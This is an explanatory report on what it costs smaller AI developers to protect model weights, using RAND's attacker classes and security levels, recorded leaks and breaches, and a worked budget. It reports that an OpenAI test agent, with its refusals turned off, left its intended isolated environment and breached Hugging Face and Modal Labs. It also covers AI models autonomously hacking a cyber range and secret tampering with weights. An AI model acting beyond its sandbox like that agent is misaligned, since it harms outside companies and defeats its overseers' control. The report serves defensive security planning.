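# Can smaller AI developers afford to protect model weights against serious attackers?

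## What has to be protected, and from whom?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, has billions of them, stored in files. Anyone who has those files and knows the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged and connected) can run the model. Companies that sell access to a model therefore usually keep the weights on servers they control and let customers use the model only over the internet.

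Weight theft was at first a commercial concern. It became a public policy issue around 2023, when governments and the largest AI laboratories began to consider that a stolen model might help its new owner carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, without the developer's safeguards. Nearly all the detailed work on preventing theft is aimed at the largest laboratories. Many smaller organisations also train or heavily modify models, and it is much less clear that they can afford comparable protection and still have enough left for research.

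### Why a copy is worth stealing

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it, which costs far less. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND that much subsequent work draws on, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that running a model of that class cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but might work it out from the structure of the weights.

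A stolen copy gives the same answers as the original because it contains the same numbers. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from a British defence think tank, distinguishes the model (the trained artefact, with its architecture and weights) from the larger system it is built into. Filters, usage monitoring and account bans belong to the system, so the thief does not get them, which is an advantage for a malicious user. The thief also does not get the developer's staff or its next model, so the copy loses value as better models come out, but the developer cannot take it back.

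### Large files and small secrets

The largest models' weights fill terabytes, which helps the defender. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, points out that nobody can memorise a file that large or read it out over the telephone. Moving it over a network unnoticed is also hard. Most people who use the weights need only the model's output, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that returns nothing else.

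One of RAND's suggested designs for researchers who need to experiment freely is a server whose outgoing connection carries no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. A thief may not need the whole file, though. Storing each weight in only four bits still gives a decent model, and in some architectures a quarter of the weights might be dangerous on their own. RAND therefore advises treating the file as at most a tenth of its real size, which would still take about 28 years to copy.

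The margin shrinks as models get smaller, which matters a good deal for smaller developers. A model with seven billion weights takes up 3.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight, small enough to fit on a phone. It could be copied out through the same narrow connection in one year. A tighter limit would restore the margin but restrict researchers' work. RAND's example of a ceiling, 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, would leave all the researchers together with about 96 kilobytes of output a day. RAND says that limits of this kind may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous.

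Ideas and code have no such margin at any size. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel to RAND's work on weights, describe how the techniques behind a model are scattered across source code, documents, chat messages and the heads of employees, and how an important one could leak through an overheard phone call. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, puts numbers on the contrast: a spy after the weights of a leading model has to move about 2 terabytes in a month, and a spy after the month's most useful research secrets about 1 kilobyte. (Dean calls this a ratio of about a million. The figures give two billion.)

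Stolen ideas can be more valuable than stolen weights because they improve every later model, but only to an attacker with the chips, data and engineers to train one. A criminal group, for example, has much more use for a finished model than for a training recipe. Weights are useful to more kinds of attacker, and they are also easier to guard.

### Theft and tampering

Exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a system, leaves the original intact. In an integrity attack, someone secretly alters the training data, the code or the weights, so that the developer ships a model with a fault or a hidden behaviour. RAND's security levels cover only theft, so a developer could fully meet one of them and still be vulnerable to integrity attacks. The large size of the weight file makes it harder to steal but doesn't prevent sabotage, because an attacker may need to get only a small amount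 of data into the system.

For a developer that publishes its weights, tampering is the main concern. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Users still depend on the published file being the one the developer meant to release.

### RAND's two scales

RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by the resources behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop attacks in the class with the same number.

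| Class and typical attacker | People | Time | Budget per operation | Already in hand | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | SL2: likely stops most of them |
| OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3: likely stops them |
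| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, in varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4: likely stops most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most of them |

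The classes are thresholds on a continuum, and attackers in each class can do everything that less capable classes can. The assurance in the last column gets weaker further down the table. In 2024, RAND thought that no one could reach SL5 yet, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

"Serious attacker" means OC3 or above. OC3 includes both a lone disgruntled researcher with no budget and a ten-person criminal gang. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. A small organisation may be too obscure to interest a gang, but it has potential insiders like any other employer.

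To build the scales, RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 in its report's conclusion), including 14 staff members of leading AI companies and six government information-security specialists. With their help, it listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery, and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

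The experts then helped score each vector for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success against an average technology company with basic security, and a score of 5 means the chance is more than 80 percent. Social engineering, or tricking staff into giving access, scores 3 (a 40 to 60 percent chance) even for amateurs. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3. Training an agent and getting them hired scores 1 for OC1 through OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. RAND generally assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the attack it counters, then revised the assignments over several rounds with the experts.

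These are pooled expert judgments, and they are more reliable for the lower levels than for the upper ones. The experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would hold against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Any estimate of what SL4 or SL5 costs therefore rests on disputed judgments.

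RAND lists measures for each level but gives no prices. The closest it comes is the size of the security team, which at SL3 is two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger. RAND said the levels were a rough guide and not a standard, but that is changing. The agenda for a workshop on data-centre security at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists one talk on a RAND standard for SL3 and another on SL5 requirements for data centres.

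### Why the attacker's budget is not the defender's bill

The attacker's budget, shown in the budget column, has little to do with how much a developer must spend on defence. A million dollars of defence does not necessarily stop a million-dollar attack.

The budgets leave out what the attacker already owns. In RAND's example, an analyst estimates that a way of taking over the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that developed one last year for another target can reuse it for far less. RAND cites a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year. Such programmes spread their costs over many victims, and the top countries can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The $10 million in the table is the additional cost of one more operation.

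The defender has to close every route to the weights, because an attacker needs only one. RAND stresses that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A company can encrypt its servers and guard its doors and still lose the weights through a second copy that a researcher made and forgot. Some routes are very cheap to exploit. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the device it is plugged into. Keeping such cables out requires rules, training and inspection for every desk in the organisation.

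The budgets also date from 2024. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, expects AI models to give increasing help to attackers with few resources. If so, a group with OC2's budget can probably do some things today that RAND thought required OC3.

Defenders can also spread some of their costs. A large cloud provider guards its data centres once for all its customers, and RAND accepts storage with a standard provider as meeting SL2's requirement for guarded premises. A start-up therefore gets that protection as part of its ordinary cloud bill. Estimating the rest of its costs means adding up the other measures one by one, including those that take time instead of money.

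### Smaller developers, and what "afford" means

A smaller developer is any organisation that trains or substantially modifies models without the resources of the few leading laboratories. The three main kinds have different things to lose.

Start-ups depend on investment and on revenue from their models. Their weights may be their most valuable asset, and a slow year can put them out of business. Academic labs run on grants, often use computers shared with the rest of a university, and have a changing group of students and visitors. They intend to publish their work, so secrecy conflicts with their usual practice. Open-weight developers publish their weights for anyone to download. They need secrecy only until release, or for models they decide to hold back, and after release they need users to be able to trust the file. These groups overlap, since a start-up may publish one model and sell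 access to another.

Not all smaller developers need strong protection for their weights. RAND excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure, and that must include plenty of small models. Developers that can afford protection may still not buy it. IAPS expects private firms to underinvest because much of the harm from a breach falls on other people.

Whether a developer can afford a given level comes down to three tests, and failing any one of them is enough.

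- **Money.** Can the developer pay the initial outlay and the yearly running costs, and still pay for the training and research that it exists to do?
- **Skilled people.** Can it hire and keep the specialists? RAND's two dozen would be 60 percent of the staff of a 40-person start-up. At least one of them should have hands-on experience with hacking operations of the kind that capable states run, and few people have that.
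- **Research speed.** Can it survive the slowdown? Many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging models and for studying how they work inside, read the weights directly, which RAND's SL3 rules out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about the protection of ideas, expect the constraints to become noticeable at the third level and to reshape how an organisation works at the fourth and fifth.

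Extra money does not automatically fix a shortage of specialists or a loss of research speed. A grant can buy servers, but it cannot quickly produce an experienced specialist. If security measures slow a start-up's research by a third, a company with 18 months of funding in effect loses six months of work, even if someone else paid for the security.

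## How likely is a serious attack on a smaller developer?

How much protection a smaller developer needs depends on who is likely to attack it. Few incidents are on public record. The two models known to have leaked did so through people with authorized access, and the intruders who broke into smaller AI companies seem to have mostly wanted things other than the models.

### Two leaks and no confirmed theft

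In 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was Llama, whose weights Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and from then on anyone could download them.

The other case involved Mistral, a French start-up then less than a year old. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and people noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

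Meta and Mistral had both given copies of their weights to outsiders, and each leak required only one recipient to pass the files on. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in, let alone a sophisticated one. A start-up that ships weights to a customer, or a university lab that shares them with another university, runs the same risk today, and better security on its own servers won't reduce it.

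The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, presumably not counting leaks by people with authorised access. No company appears to have confirmed one in 2026 either. The nearest candidate is a breach at the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, which confirmed that intruders had copied pseudonymised patient data from its clinical trials. Kyrkos reports in *The Novo Nordisk breach hit patient data and proprietary AI models* that the intruders also took AI models, but this appears to rest on the attackers' own claims.

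### What intruders took in 2026

Criminals broke into smaller AI companies in 2026. Fireworks AI, a start-up founded in 2022 that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in one month (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). On 6 October the company discovered that a well-known criminal group had taken billing information and "secrets", the digital keys that let a person or program log in.

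The other breach came through a supplier. On 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later they used the provider to reach the development machines and ran their own program there. They accessed invoices, payment records, datasets and "other AI-related data". Greig doesn't mention weights among the losses, though "other AI-related data" could include them.

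The thieves' motive seems to have been access to AI models. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) reports that Fireworks blamed an "LLMjacking" group, meaning criminals who steal access to models to use or sell it. Such a group wants working accounts and computing that someone else pays for, and it can get both without copying any weights. The breach also affected Fireworks' customers. The intruders used stolen credentials to reach Uber's account and took personal data on at least 7,870 people in three US states. Ofonagoro's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (2026) reports that the breach exposed the AI chats of some users of Notion, a workplace software company.

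An AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July and exposed internal datasets and user credentials, the company disclosed. When Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) was published, Hugging Face had not said whose agent it was and was still checking whether it had also reached customers' or partners' datasets. OpenAI then admitted that the agent was its own. According to ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*, OpenAI had been testing models' hacking skills, with some of their usual refusals turned off, in an environment it meant to be isolated. Stanciuc's *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (2026) reports that the agent also compromised an account at Modal Labs, a cloud firm.

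No human seems to have picked Hugging Face or Modal Labs as a target, so obscurity may protect a company less than it once did. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites researchers who called the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable.

Fireworks, Hugging Face and Modal Labs host other people's work, which makes them more attractive targets than a 40-person start-up with one model. But such start-ups are their customers, and a breach at the host can compromise them too. A smaller developer should therefore expect to face an OC3 attack (one by an organised criminal group or an insider) sooner or later, either directly or through a supplier. There is much less evidence that the attackers would be after its weights.

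### What the record misses

Copying model weights leaves the original intact, so the owner may never notice a theft. A state that steals a model has strong reasons to use it secretly. The Llama and Mistral leaks became known only because the leakers published the files.

Companies that do notice a breach may not disclose it publicly. Early in 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and stole details about the design of its technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of the theft only when the New York Times reported it the following year. According to The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, OpenAI didn't announce the breach because the intruder had taken no customer data.

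Uber, by contrast, filed notices with several state attorneys general, because US states require companies to report the loss of personal data, which does not include model weights. This may be why the public knows how many drivers the Fireworks breaches affected but very little about the AI-related data.

A fair number of weight thefts could therefore have happened without any becoming public. For illustration, if each theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that ten thefts would all stay hidden would be about 35 percent (0.9 to the tenth power). Nobody knows the real proportion that becomes public. It is probably lower for small companies, which have fewer people reading the logs, and lower still when the thief is a state.

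### Would a state bother?

The record contains little evidence, so arguments about whether states would attack smaller developers have to rest mostly on the states' motives.

The best reason for a state to pass over smaller developers is that it can get an equally good model for free. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones at hacking. In its more recent results, covered in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the lag was about seven months on a simulated attack on a company network. These tests cover only hacking, but few smaller developers have a general-purpose model that is better than the best free one.

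The known targets also suggest that attackers favour leading laboratories. US agencies accuse six Chinese firms of copying American models through their outputs. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the models were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, all from leading laboratories. States also have to ration their better teams, because the OC4 operations that a top country can mount in a year must also cover foreign ministries, armies and defence contractors.

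The argument that attackers can use free models instead of stealing one fails for specialised models. A start-up may have trained a model on private laboratory data to design proteins or find faults in radar signals, and there may be no public equivalent. A spy cannot judge such a model's value from its score on general tests. If the claim about Novo Nordisk is true, someone has already considered models of this kind worth stealing.

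A state may also attack a small developer to reach its customers. The people who broke into Fireworks got from there to Uber, and a start-up with a defence contractor or a large laboratory among its customers could be used in the same way. Information from one breach can also help attackers reach another victim. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes outsiders who reached a restricted Anthropic model with the help of information from a data breach. As far as is known, they gained use of the model but did not obtain its weights.

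The third consideration is easy entry, which makes less valuable targets worth attacking, though it is not a motive on its own. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) says that attackers used to ignore niche and custom systems because each took too much manual work, and that AI agents now do that work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a compatible view in its annual review. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and to let them work at a larger scale.

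Most smaller developers seem unlikely to face a state operation aimed at their weights. The exceptions are developers whose model does something valuable that no public model does, and developers with a trusted connection to an organisation that a state already wants to get into. Both kinds should plan for OC4, even if they have only ten employees.

### What an attack costs now

The best evidence on how AI changes the price of an attack comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research, so it is a closer match for an AI start-up than a bank or power station would be. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the NCSC reviewed the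 design. Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a weak route for the model to find.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts at the UK's hardest cyber test. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, while the best took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

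AI models had been getting better at cyberattacks quickly. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended cyber range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The conditions of the Zero Energy test mostly helped the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) goes through them:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.
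- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. They still had no login credentials.
- The network had automated defences but no staff watching it, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice.
- The network was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or real users. That meant fewer ways in, but also less to search.

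Some of these limitations matter less for a smaller developer than for a large company. A 40-person start-up, unlike a bank, usually doesn't have people watching its network at all hours. The accidental foothold spared the models a step, but even an amateur can often manage that step by tricking an employee. The missing cloud systems are a bigger gap, since most start-ups run almost entirely on them. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

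The safeguards affect the price more. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra with protections against this kind of use and reserves a more permissive version for approved security professionals, so a criminal should not be able to buy the same attack for $168. Open-weight models are the obvious way around this, because whoever runs one can remove its safeguards, and they are also cheap. According to The Decoder, a range test of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. These costs are per attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

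If open models stay about seven months behind, one will match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. This date is a guess based on a single range, and AISI has warned that a narrow gap in the past does not show whether open models will reproduce the latest jumps.

The attacks that defenders see are more ordinary. On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's summary in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), attackers are combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one such tool, Artex, which was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. The software searches continuously for weaknesses and costs little to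 run, but none of the weaknesses it exploits are new. The NCSC thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

This is good news for smaller developers, because good practice of that kind (installing updates promptly, keeping track of keys and protecting interfaces) is the cheapest part of security. But the NCSC can only report on attacks that somebody detected. It describes the current tools as noisy and easy to spot, and warns that future ones may be stealthier.

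A week later it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two posts may be consistent, since the November one concerns cheap tools that attackers already have and the December one responds to what leading models can now do.

### Do RAND's budget classes still hold?

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than a day and cost a sixth of an OC1 amateur's $1,000 budget. An OC2 budget would pay for nearly sixty such runs.

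It is hard to say which class of human attacker would have done as well as the model, because there seems to be no human team's time on Zero Energy to compare with the model's five hours. (Thesis9 points out that the five months cited in some press coverage were the time AISI spent building the network.) Original research against a hardened network does sound more like the work of OC3's ten professionals than of OC2's lone opportunist. If so, the budgets for the lower classes are out of date for attacks over a network, or will be once a model this good is available without safeguards.

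Models have had less success with the hardest tasks. The security firm Irregular tests models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the challenges graded Hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of those graded Elite. GPT-6 Astra's successor may already do better.

Much of a state's advantage over other attackers comes from things other than software. A better hacking model doesn't make an employee much cheaper to bribe, and it doesn't provide intercepted communications or legal cover.

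RAND's classes therefore still describe what an operation can do, but their cost figures no longer show who can pay for it. Those figures are the most outdated part of the scale, and a start-up that settles for SL2 because it thinks nobody would spend $1 million to rob it is relying on them. They remain a reasonable guide to the cost of bribery or planting an employee.

States benefit from cheaper attacks too. If AI takes over much of the work in an OC4 operation, a country can mount more of them each year and will reach lower-priority targets. This could happen fairly soon. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the leading models can complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months.

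## What does it cost to keep out criminals and insiders?

A start-up can meet SL1 and SL2 largely by switching on features it already pays for, plus a few purchases. By the estimates below, a 30-person start-up would spend about $57,000 a year on SL1 and about $300,000 in the first year on SL2. SL3 costs several times as much because it has to protect the weights even from employees who use them every day.

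### SL1: what comes with a cloud account

A large cloud provider guards its data centres and usually lets a start-up encrypt its stored files by changing a setting. Most of SL1's other measures are settings too. Staff log in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to their phone (multifactor login). Only people who need the source code and the weights can open them, and a log records who opened the weights and when. Screens lock after about a minute.

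RAND accepts a one-person security team at this level. It advises small organisations to buy standard security products, because home-made ones are more likely to introduce new weaknesses than to fix old ones.

SL1 costs about $57,000 a year if antivirus and login software cost $20 per employee per month and one person spends a quarter of their time on security at $95 an hour. The hourly rate comes from a US government estimate discussed below. RAND considers SL1 reliable against only the most trivial attackers.

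### SL2: tracking every copy

At SL2, the weights may be stored only on servers, not on laptops. The start-up has to block unauthorised copies or search its network for them regularly. It keeps the encryption keys in a separate key-management service, and it writes its logs to storage that nobody can edit, so an intruder can't delete the record of what they did. These measures take engineers' time but little money.

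Hardware security keys, small devices that staff plug in or tap, replace phone codes. At roughly $50 each, two keys for each of 30 employees cost about $3,000. RAND also suggests that staff tap their key again for any sensitive action if more than about a minute has passed since the last tap.

The start-up also has to hire an accredited outside firm for a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in and report how they did it. Two testers working for two weeks at $260 an hour would cost about $42,000.

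The most expensive new requirement is a qualified team that can respond to a breach at any hour. Keeping one person on duty for all 8,760 hours of the year at $95 an hour costs $832,200 and takes at least four full-time employees. ISACA's *What Government Contractors Should Know About the US DoD’s CMMC Guidelines* predicted that the cost of round-the-clock monitoring would keep many small organisations out of the top levels of an earlier Pentagon standard. But RAND allows the team to be external and on call. If a security firm split the cost of one round-the-clock post among ten clients, each would pay about $83,000 a year, plus the firm's profit.

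These two items, plus the government's estimate for a small firm's basic security controls, bring the cost of SL2 to about $300,000 in the first year and $229,000 a year after that. These totals exclude bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses), which a start-up can set as low as it likes.

SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at this level. It probably wouldn't have prevented the Llama or Mistral leaks either.

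### SL3: using weights without reading them

At SL3, the start-up has to assume that the attacker is already an employee or has an employee's account. Even people who are allowed to use the weights can no longer read them directly. They work through a narrow interface, software that runs the model for them and returns only certain kinds of result. RAND describes three ways to build one.

The first is a short list of functions that the security team has checked. Customers and most staff send in text and get text back. Researchers who want to train the model further get two more functions, neither of which returns a weight. One runs the model forwards, taking text already converted to numbers and returning the output of the last layer. The other runs it backwards, taking the direction in which that output should change and returning the matching direction of change for the input.

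Such a list is easy to get wrong. If a function returns one weight at a time, an employee who calls it a thousand times a second can copy a seven-billion-weight model in 81 days. RAND also warns against letting researchers supply their own loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors during training), because an engineer could easily write one that reveals the weights.

The second design is the server with a very slow outgoing connection. It gives researchers more freedom, but it protects small models poorly. The third is a machine with no network connection, in a room where nobody may bring phones or storage devices. Researchers can run any code there, but this is the least practical option for a start-up that rents its computing, because it would need its own machines and a secure room.

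Most start-ups would probably use the first design for their product and the second for research. They would then have to rebuild their research tools to fit, which is the largest one-off cost in the budget below.

RAND wants at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy of the full weights. Ordinary code-hosting services can enforce a second approval at almost no cost, but researchers have to wait for it. RAND also wants security staff to review sensitive actions in advance, and accepts that this may cause significant delays. In a start-up with two security employees, work could stop if both are away.

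RAND's caps on access are too loose for a small company. They allow up to 100 people to use the slow-connection server, 50 to use the isolated machine and 20 to copy the weights. A 30-person start-up could let two-thirds of its staff copy the weights and still comply, so it needs to set lower limits.

In an insider-threat programme, the company runs background checks on every employee and screens those with access to the weights every six months. It also trains staff to notice and report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40 percent of cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

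**Two independent security layers** must each keep the weights safe even if the other fails completely. Suppose a start-up encrypts its weights and limits outgoing traffic, but one administrator account controls both. A thief who gets into that account can switch off both protections, so they count as one layer. Separating them means dividing control between people, which is hard in a company where one founder holds all the master passwords.

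RAND says that no third-party service should have access to the weights, but it allows cloud storage on a network reserved for sensitive data and on machines that no other customer shares. Read strictly, the rule would stop a start-up from using a hosting company such as Fireworks to run its model, or from giving a customer a copy as Mistral did. The start-up might lose cheaper hosting or a sale, neither of which would appear in its security budget.

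The table sorts the main measures at each level by the kind of cost involved.

| Level | Nearly free | Bought | Staff time | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor login, access limits, basic logs, screen locks | Cloud storage, antivirus, firewall | Part of one person's job, including a yearly internal review | Nothing |
| SL2 | Weights kept on servers only, logs that nobody can edit | Hardware keys, email filtering, outside penetration test | Searches for stray copies, fake phishing emails to test staff, supplier reviews | Response team on call, in-house or external |
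| SL3 | Two-person approval, decoy copies of the weights | Dedicated machines, top-class outside testers, background checks | Narrow interface, advance review of sensitive actions, insider programme | The same on-call team, now also answering automatic alerts |

Decoy copies of the weights set off an alert if anyone opens them. They cost almost nothing, but many of the experts RAND consulted thought they didn't work.

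### What the US government's figures include

RAND says an SL3 developer should follow two US government standards. NIST SP 800-171 has 110 requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Defense Department's three-level scheme for checking its contractors' security. Level 2 covers the same 110 requirements, and Level 3 adds 24 stricter ones.

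The Department of Defense's final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), estimates that an initial Level 2 certification costs a small firm $101,752, or $104,670 over the three years that a certificate lasts. It estimates that Level 3 engineering costs a one-time $2.7 million plus $490,000 a year.

The outside assessors receive $31,234, less than a third of the Level 2 figure. The firm's own consultants cost another $45,809, and most of the rest is managers' time. The Department of Defense warned that these are not market prices. ExecutiveGov reports that one mock Level 2 assessment cost $40,000.

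The Level 2 figure covers only the cost of proving that the 110 controls are in place. The Department of Defense left out the cost of installing and running them because its contractors should have had them since the end of 2017. Level 3 costs come on top of Level 2 costs. Many contractors never installed the controls properly. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions a 2022 review of ten research contractors that found all ten in breach of the standard. The paper says fixing such gaps can cost more than the assessment.

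A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, would extend the NIST standard to contractors outside defence, so it estimates the cost of starting from nothing. In the first year, a small firm would need 1,560 hours of work at $95 an hour and $27,500 of hardware and software, a total of $175,700. Each later year would cost it $103,800. A larger firm would spend $683,400 in the first year and $574,000 a year after that.

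Adding these estimates together gives the full cost for a small firm that starts with nothing and reaches Level 3.

| Item | First year | Each later year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing and running the 110 controls | $175,700 | $103,800 | $383,300 |
| Level 2 certification | $101,752 | $1,459 | $104,670 |
| Level 3 engineering | $3,190,000 | $490,000 | $4,170,000 |
| Level 3 assessment | $9,050 | $1,876 | $12,802 |
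| Total | $3,476,502 | $597,135 | $4,670,772 |

The first-year engineering figure includes $490,000 of running costs, because the Department of Defense charges them from the year of certification.

The SBA (2026), the US agency for small businesses, provides an independent check on the Level 2 part. It estimates that a small firm's total costs can reach about $593,800 per certification with outside assessors, or $388,600 if the firm assesses itself. The first two rows of the table add up to about $488,000 over three years, or about $420,000 with self-assessment. If the SBA's figures also cover three years, the two sets of estimates are within about a quarter of each other, even though the SBA opposed the requirement and had a reason to stress its cost.

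The Level 3 figure of $2.7 million is much less certain. It works out at $112,500 for each of the 24 extra requirements, compared with about $1,600 for each of the first 110. The extra requirements are harder, but a seventyfold difference suggests that the two estimates also used different methods. The Department of Defense relied on its own specialists' judgment for the Level 3 figure and did not itemise it.

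In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the phase of CMMC that would have made outside assessment common. It still enforces the 110 requirements through self-assessment and government checks, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The suspension makes little difference to a start-up's budget, because RAND asks developers to adopt the measures, not to get certified.

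### A worked budget for a 30-person start-up

The budget below gives a low and a high estimate. The hourly rates and tool prices come from the two government documents. The team sizes, test lengths, extra cost of dedicated machines and price of background checks are assumptions, which a start-up should replace with real quotes.

- The start-up has 30 employees, spends $2 million a year on rented computing, and has no security beyond its cloud provider's defaults. Its landlord provides guards and cameras for the office.
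- It employs two security staff in the low version and five in the high one. A working year is 2,080 hours. The low version uses the $95 rate, or $197,600 a year per person. The high version uses $190.52, the Department of Defense's rate for a director, or about $396,000 a year.
- An outside firm provides round-the-clock response. It splits the $832,200 cost of one post among ten clients (low) or three (high).
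- Tools cost what the Federal Register estimates for a small firm (low) or a larger one (high).
- One engineer builds the narrow interface in six months (low), or two engineers take a year (high). The security staff then maintain it.
- Dedicated machines on a restricted network add 5 percent (low) or 20 percent (high) to the computing bill.
- Each year, three outside testers work for four weeks (low) or four testers work for ten weeks (high), at $260.28 an hour.
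- In the low version, an initial background check costs $200 per employee. Eight people have access to the weights, and screening them costs $500 each, twice a year. Every employee gets eight hours of training a year.
- In the high version, the initial check costs $1,000. Twenty people have access, each screening costs $2,500, and everyone gets 24 hours of training. Both versions charge training time at the same hourly rates as security staff.

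| Thousands of dollars | Low, first year | Low, later years | High, first year | High, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | 395 | 395 | 1,981 | 1,981 |
| Round-the-clock response | 83 | 83 | 277 | 277 |
| Tools | 28 | 5 | 140 | 80 |
| Narrow interface | 99 | 0 | 793 | 0 |
| Dedicated machines | 100 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Outside testing | 125 | 125 | 416 | 416 |
| Insider controls | 37 | 31 | 267 | 237 |
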